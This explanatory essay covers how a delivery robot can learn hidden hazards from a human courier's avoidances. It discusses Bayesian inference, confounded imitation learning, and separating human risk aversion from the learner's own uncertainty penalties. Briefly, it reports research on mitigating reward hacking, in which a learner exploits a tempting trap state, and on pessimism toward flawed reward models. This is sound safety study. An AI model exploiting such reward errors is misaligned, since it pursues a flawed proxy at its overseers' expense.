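Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the yard contains a hazard it cannot see. If there is one, the courier avoids the yard on 95% of trips. If there is none, the avoidance rate $a$ depends on the human model: 10% for a risk-neutral courier and 80% for a timid one. After $n$ avoidances in a row, Bayes' rule gives

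$$P(\text{hazard} \mid n) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95^n}{0.1 \times 0.95^n + 0.9 \times a^n}$$

The timid courier in this calculation is much more nervous than the original courier, who avoids the yard on only about 28% of trips (shown in the table for comparison).

| Avoidances in a row | Risk-neutral model (10%) | Original courier (28%) | Timid model (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
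| 1 | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 91% | 56% | 14% |
| 3 | 99% | 81% | 16% |

After the same three trips, one robot is almost certain there is a hazard, while the robot using the timid model has barely changed its estimate. The second robot would need about 40 avoidances in a row to become 99% certain, and a single trip through the yard would cancel about eight of them.

In practice, the robot will be unsure how timid the courier is. If it starts by giving the two extreme models equal probability, then seeing the courier avoid the yard three times raises the probability that the courier is timid from 50% to 86%, but raises the probability of a hazard only from 10% to 27%. If the robot then learns that this courier readily accepts gambles with stated odds, and so is risk-neutral, the probability of a hazard rises to 99%, even though the robot has seen nothing new at the yard.

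Steinhardt and Evans describe the general problem in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. If a person has more information than the observer thinks, a plan that looks irrational may be the best one available. Accurate predictions would not reveal the observer's mistake. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. Similarly, a robot that attributes the person's choice to timidity and one that attributes it to a possible drain will both predict the main road every day, so they will be equally accurate.

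Real delivery drivers have this kind of knowledge. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) reports that experienced drivers know their area and customers firsthand and often leave the planned route. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) lists congestion, parking and fuel stations among the reasons, none of which appears in the planner's objective. Amazon released a large set of real routes so that researchers could learn to plan like an expert driver, according to *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023). But *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning* warns that drivers' changes can also waste fuel and time across the whole system.

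A hidden factor can mislead a learner even when nobody is timid. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver reacts when the car in front slows down, but the learner does not observe the deceleration. The deceleration also affects the distance between the cars, so the learner cannot properly separate its effect from that of the driver's action. Standard IRL may then produce a policy that does worse than the driver. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert can see from hidden noise that the expert cannot. The courier's avoidance of the drain is informative because the courier can see it. If the courier had missed the drain too, the courier's choices would not reflect it.

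### When three avoidances are worth only one

The calculation counts each avoidance as independent evidence. If the courier chooses a route on Monday and keeps to it all week, three trips reflect only one decision. The probability of a hazard is then 51% under the risk-neutral model instead of 99%, and 12% under the timid model instead of 16%.

A harmless standing reason has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the depot has told the courier to stay out of the yard because of noise complaints. Under the risk-neutral model, three avoidances then make a hazard only 65% probable, and further avoidances do not raise the figure, because the instruction would explain them all. The risk-neutral model can therefore mislead too. A robot that uses it and treats the courier's choices as independent will be far too sure of hazards that do not exist.

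Watching three couriers instead of one helps only if they decide independently. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of economic models, describes situations in which the best-informed person acts first and everyone else follows, regardless of their own information. We then learn nothing new from the followers' actions, so if two couriers avoid the yard because a colleague does, their choices are no extra evidence of a drain.

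People also tend to give too little weight to what others do. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, cite a meta-analysis of 13 experiments in which subjects gave other people's choices less weight than would have earned them the most. In their own model, observers underrate the quality of other people's information. If the underrating is mild, the group learns faster, because each person's action reveals more of what that person privately knows, but each individual does worse. In a fleet of robots, the others would learn about the drain from one that ignored the couriers and drove into the yard. That might be acceptable if a mistake wasted a minute, but not if it injured someone.

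The effect of a small error about timidity depends on where the evidence comes from. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, show that a single observer who slightly misreads a steady stream of direct signals still ends up approximately right. But in a population whose members learn mainly from one another, even a tiny error about other people's tastes or attitudes to risk can make everyone certain of the same false conclusion. One robot watching a courier who looks into the yard every day is closer to the single observer, while a fleet that learns from its own members' routes is closer to the population and would need regular direct inspections of the yards to keep its beliefs accurate.

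### Estimating what the recordings leave out

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assume that the demonstrator is an expert and ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the demonstrator's choices to make sense. In their example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

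Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded episodes and freezes it. It then finds, for each episode, the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the choices look nearly optimal. The size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing, but not what it was.

They tried this on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment, and intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the simplest navigation task, the demonstrator went left or right at a junction based on a fact hidden from the learner. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted 67.9% of the choices at the junction and almost all choices elsewhere. The adjustments raised accuracy at the junction to 99.6%.

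| Task | What the learner could not see | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | one yes-or-no fact | 1.2 |
| Navigation | two independent yes-or-no facts | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | one weakly predictive variable | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | everything except time | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | nothing that was in the records | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | everything except time | 13.66 |

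The higher accuracy is weak evidence, because a method that can adjust the reward separately for every episode should fit better. The sizes of the adjustments are stronger evidence, since they grew as Benac and colleagues hid more information. In the intensive-care data, adding variables that predicted little barely changed the size. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things that doctors saw at the bedside or inconsistency between doctors. The method cannot distinguish the two, because it assumes from the start that the doctors are experts.

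For the courier's robot, this approach would work best on a hazard that comes and goes. If the drain is open only on some days, the courier will make different choices in situations that look identical in the records, and the method will flag the yard. If the drain is always open, the courier will always avoid the yard, so the first step will give the yard a low reward and the second step will have nothing left to adjust. Benac and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their design that the method can entirely miss a permanent danger.

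### One setting for two kinds of caution

The robot can also lose its protection when somebody tries to make it less timid. Suppose it has one caution setting, the share of worst results that it averages, for both the courier's risk aversion and its own uncertainty. With the setting at the worst 10% and the penalties in layers, the shortcut scores −2.3, so the robot refuses a yard that the original courier uses on most days. The depot also decides that forklift delays average out over the year and that the robot should stop copying the courier's fear of them. The designer therefore moves the setting to 100%, the plain average.

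This stops the robot from being too timid, but it also changes the learner's penalty, which the same setting controlled. The table compares this robot with one that has a separate setting for each kind of caution. The unfamiliar yard has the same estimated average of 10 and the same outcome risk, but twice the reward uncertainty.

| Yard | One setting, worst 10% | One setting, plain average | Two settings, only the human penalty off |
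|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (uncertainty 4) | −2.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar (uncertainty 8) | −9.3 | 10.0 | −4.0 |

The robot with two settings uses the familiar yard and stays out of the unfamiliar one. The robot with one setting now enters both yards, and would do so no matter how uncertain it was.

A smaller change does less damage. With the single setting at the worst 38%, the familiar yard also scores 3.0, and the robot stays out of yards once its uncertainty exceeds about 7.0. With two settings, the limit is 5.7. However, a designer who only watches the familiar yard has no reason to stop at 38%, because nothing there gets worse as the setting rises towards 100%. The designer is also under pressure to keep raising it. Brown and colleagues mention a car that nobody would want to own, because it attends only to unlikely disasters and so never merges onto a busy motorway.

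Published methods do contain shared settings. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the action's estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the learner's own estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the people who rated the action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ, but Singha fixes both at 0.5 and varies $\lambda$, which scales the two penalties together. Disagreement among raters is not the same as risk aversion, so this is a parallel to the courier's case and not an instance of it.

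The formula also has its own weakness, because the penalty never turns a positive value negative. Singha presents this as an advantage. But if the main road is worth 0 and the yard's estimated value is 10, the yard's score stays above 0 however large the uncertainties are, so the robot always chooses the yard.

Hahami and colleagues use one number, $\beta$, to control two safeguards in language model training, the KL penalty and pessimism about the reward model. They acknowledge that they do this for simplicity. Raising $\beta$ strengthens the KL penalty but weakens the pessimism, so a developer who raises it to keep the language model close to the reference also reduces the protection against errors in the reward model, perhaps without meaning to.

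### Caution that passes the wrong test

A robot can behave cautiously in every test with no protection against the unfamiliar. Suppose one robot has learned the revealed value of 4.73 and plans by the plain average, so its only caution is what it absorbed from the courier. Another robot has corrected the value to 10 and subtracts a penalty for its own uncertainty. The testers ask each robot to choose between the familiar yard and the main road, then between the yard and the side street with its sure 7. Finally, they add a loading pit, which did not appear in any demonstration, to the yard. The estimated averages stay the same, but the second robot's uncertainty doubles to 8.

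| Test | Only the courier's caution | Only the learner's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar yard or main road (0) | yard (4.7) | yard (3.0) |
| Familiar yard or side street (7) | side street | side street |
| Yard with pit or main road (0) | yard (4.7) | main road (yard scores −4.0) |

The robots behave the same way in the first two tests and differ only at the pit. Both turn down a yard with an average value of 10 for a sure 7, and a tester could reasonably describe both as careful.

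The courier's caution might have helped if the robot's data had included pits. A human model that calculates its penalty from simulated outcomes will subtract more when the simulation contains accidents. But if the robot has no data on pits, it may simulate an ordinary trip, and the human model's penalty won't increase.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* explains that testing a model on trips held back from training measures how well it predicts the same people on the same network. Researchers need to intervene, or use simulated data generated from known preferences, to find out whether the model has recovered the preferences behind the choices.

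The robot with the learner's penalty stays out of the pit only because its uncertainty rises from 4 to 8. If it cannot represent a pit, the new yard looks the same to it as the old one. Its uncertainty then stays at 4, the yard scores 3.0 and the robot drives in. The classifier in the lava experiment failed in the same way when it confidently labelled lava as something safe. A penalty protects the robot only if its posterior widens when it actually knows less.

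Training can make this worse. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method for reward models records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, which makes the model's confidence less reliable. They suggest collecting graded confidence where possible and training with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. They also suspect that designers who tune the penalty by trial and error are partly compensating for unreliable uncertainty estimates. If so, a penalty that works on familiar data could be the wrong size on other data.

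A designer can check the spread against yards whose true average later becomes known. If a standard deviation of 4 is right, the true average should be more than 5.1 below the estimate in about one yard in ten. The check should include yards unlike the ones in training, because a spread that is accurate for familiar yards can be far too small for unfamiliar ones.

### When the timid model is right

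A good objection is that people often are timid, as most were in the yellow-light and cup-stacking experiments. If the courier avoids 80% of harmless yards, the correct probability of a hazard after three avoidances is 16%, and the robot that puts it at 99% is wrong. A timid courier avoids a safe yard three times in a row about half the time, so a robot that inferred a hidden drain each time would be useless.

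The objection is right about the probability, but a 16% chance of a hazard can still be too high to accept. If the yard is worth 10 when it is safe, the robot should stay out whenever the loss from the hazard would exceed about 54. Before the three avoidances, the threshold was 90. A robot can make this comparison only if its model includes an unseen hazard as a separate possibility. If the robot starts by giving the hazard a probability of zero, no number of avoidances will change that, and each one will just make the courier seem more timid. Even a starting probability of 1% would rise to 50% after 27 independent avoidances under the timid model.

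Asking the courier is much quicker. Suppose the courier would mention a hazard 90% of the time if there were one, and 5% of the time if there weren't. If the courier mentions one, the probability rises from 16% to 77%, about as much as it would after 17 more avoidances. If the courier says nothing is wrong with the yard, it falls to about 2%. The question should be about the place and not only the courier's feelings, since "I don't like it in there" fits either explanation. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, according to the research on delivery drivers, so it probably helps to ask at the gate, while the courier is looking at whatever is wrong. Lotteries with stated odds can also help, because they measure the courier's timidity without involving the yard.

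### Switching off one source at a time

A tester can find out where a robot's caution comes from by switching off each source in turn and changing the yard. The table shows how a robot with a corrected reward and joint evaluation should score three yards, all with an estimated average of 10. Compared with the familiar yard, the busy yard has twice the outcome risk and the unfamiliar yard has twice the reward uncertainty.

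| Caution switched on | Familiar yard | Busy yard | Unfamiliar yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| human penalty only | 4.7 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| learner's penalty only | 3.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| both | 1.2 | −2.7 | −5.0 |

With only the learner's penalty on, the score should fall in the unfamiliar yard. If it stays at 3.0, the penalty is not responding to the robot's ignorance of the yard. With both penalties off, the robot should score the familiar yard at 10. A score of 4.7 would mean that the courier's caution is still in the learned reward, and no setting can remove it. With both penalties on, the robot avoids both the busy yard and the unfamiliar one, and a tester cannot tell which penalty is responsible.

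Singha ran a test much like this in a small grid world, where a trap state gave a tempting reward but harmed the true objective. The table gives the number of visits to the trap in the final evaluation.

| Uncertainty used to discount the reward | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| none | 16.2 |
| the learner's own estimates only | 4 |
| disagreement among raters only | 9 |
| both | 0 |

Estimating both uncertainties without acting on them helped little, with 13.5 trap visits. Singha plausibly argues that visits remain because the learner's estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the raters' disagreement provides a second warning. However, the raters were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic scores specifically to trap states, so their disagreement marked the traps by design. Real raters might all overlook the same trap. The score also counted only trap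 visits, and the full method's true return was still slightly negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner.

Switching off a penalty during training can be misleading. *RE-SAC* (2026), on controlling bus fleets, uses one term meant for uncertainty from chance and another meant for uncertainty from lack of data. It reports that weakening one term changed several parts of the training at once, so the comparison could not show that either term measured the kind of uncertainty it was meant to. In the controlled bus experiments, the term meant for chance brought no separate benefit. It is safer to train the robot once, freeze what it has learned and switch off the penalties only when it plans. In the courier's case, changing the human model before training would also change the learned value from 10 to 4.73, so the tester would be comparing two different robots.

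The tester also has to decide which uncertainty comes from chance and which from ignorance. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the usual model of human comparisons places all the randomness in the choice and none in the reward, so any uncertainty left in the reward model counts as ignorance. A model that allows randomness in the reward itself would divide the same data differently. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) partly avoids this problem by creating each kind of uncertainty on purpose. It reverses a known share of the preference labels to simulate chance and uses unfamiliar inputs to simulate ignorance. Its own model's estimates tracked the reversed labels, while two rival models struggled to do so.

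The same approach would work for the courier's robot. The tester could make the forklift more erratic while keeping the yard familiar, then return the forklift to its usual behavior and add something the robot has never seen. The new element is hard to choose well because testers tend to add dangers they have already thought of, and the designer may have prepared the robot for those. It would be better to let someone outside the team choose, ideally a courier who has worked in other yards.
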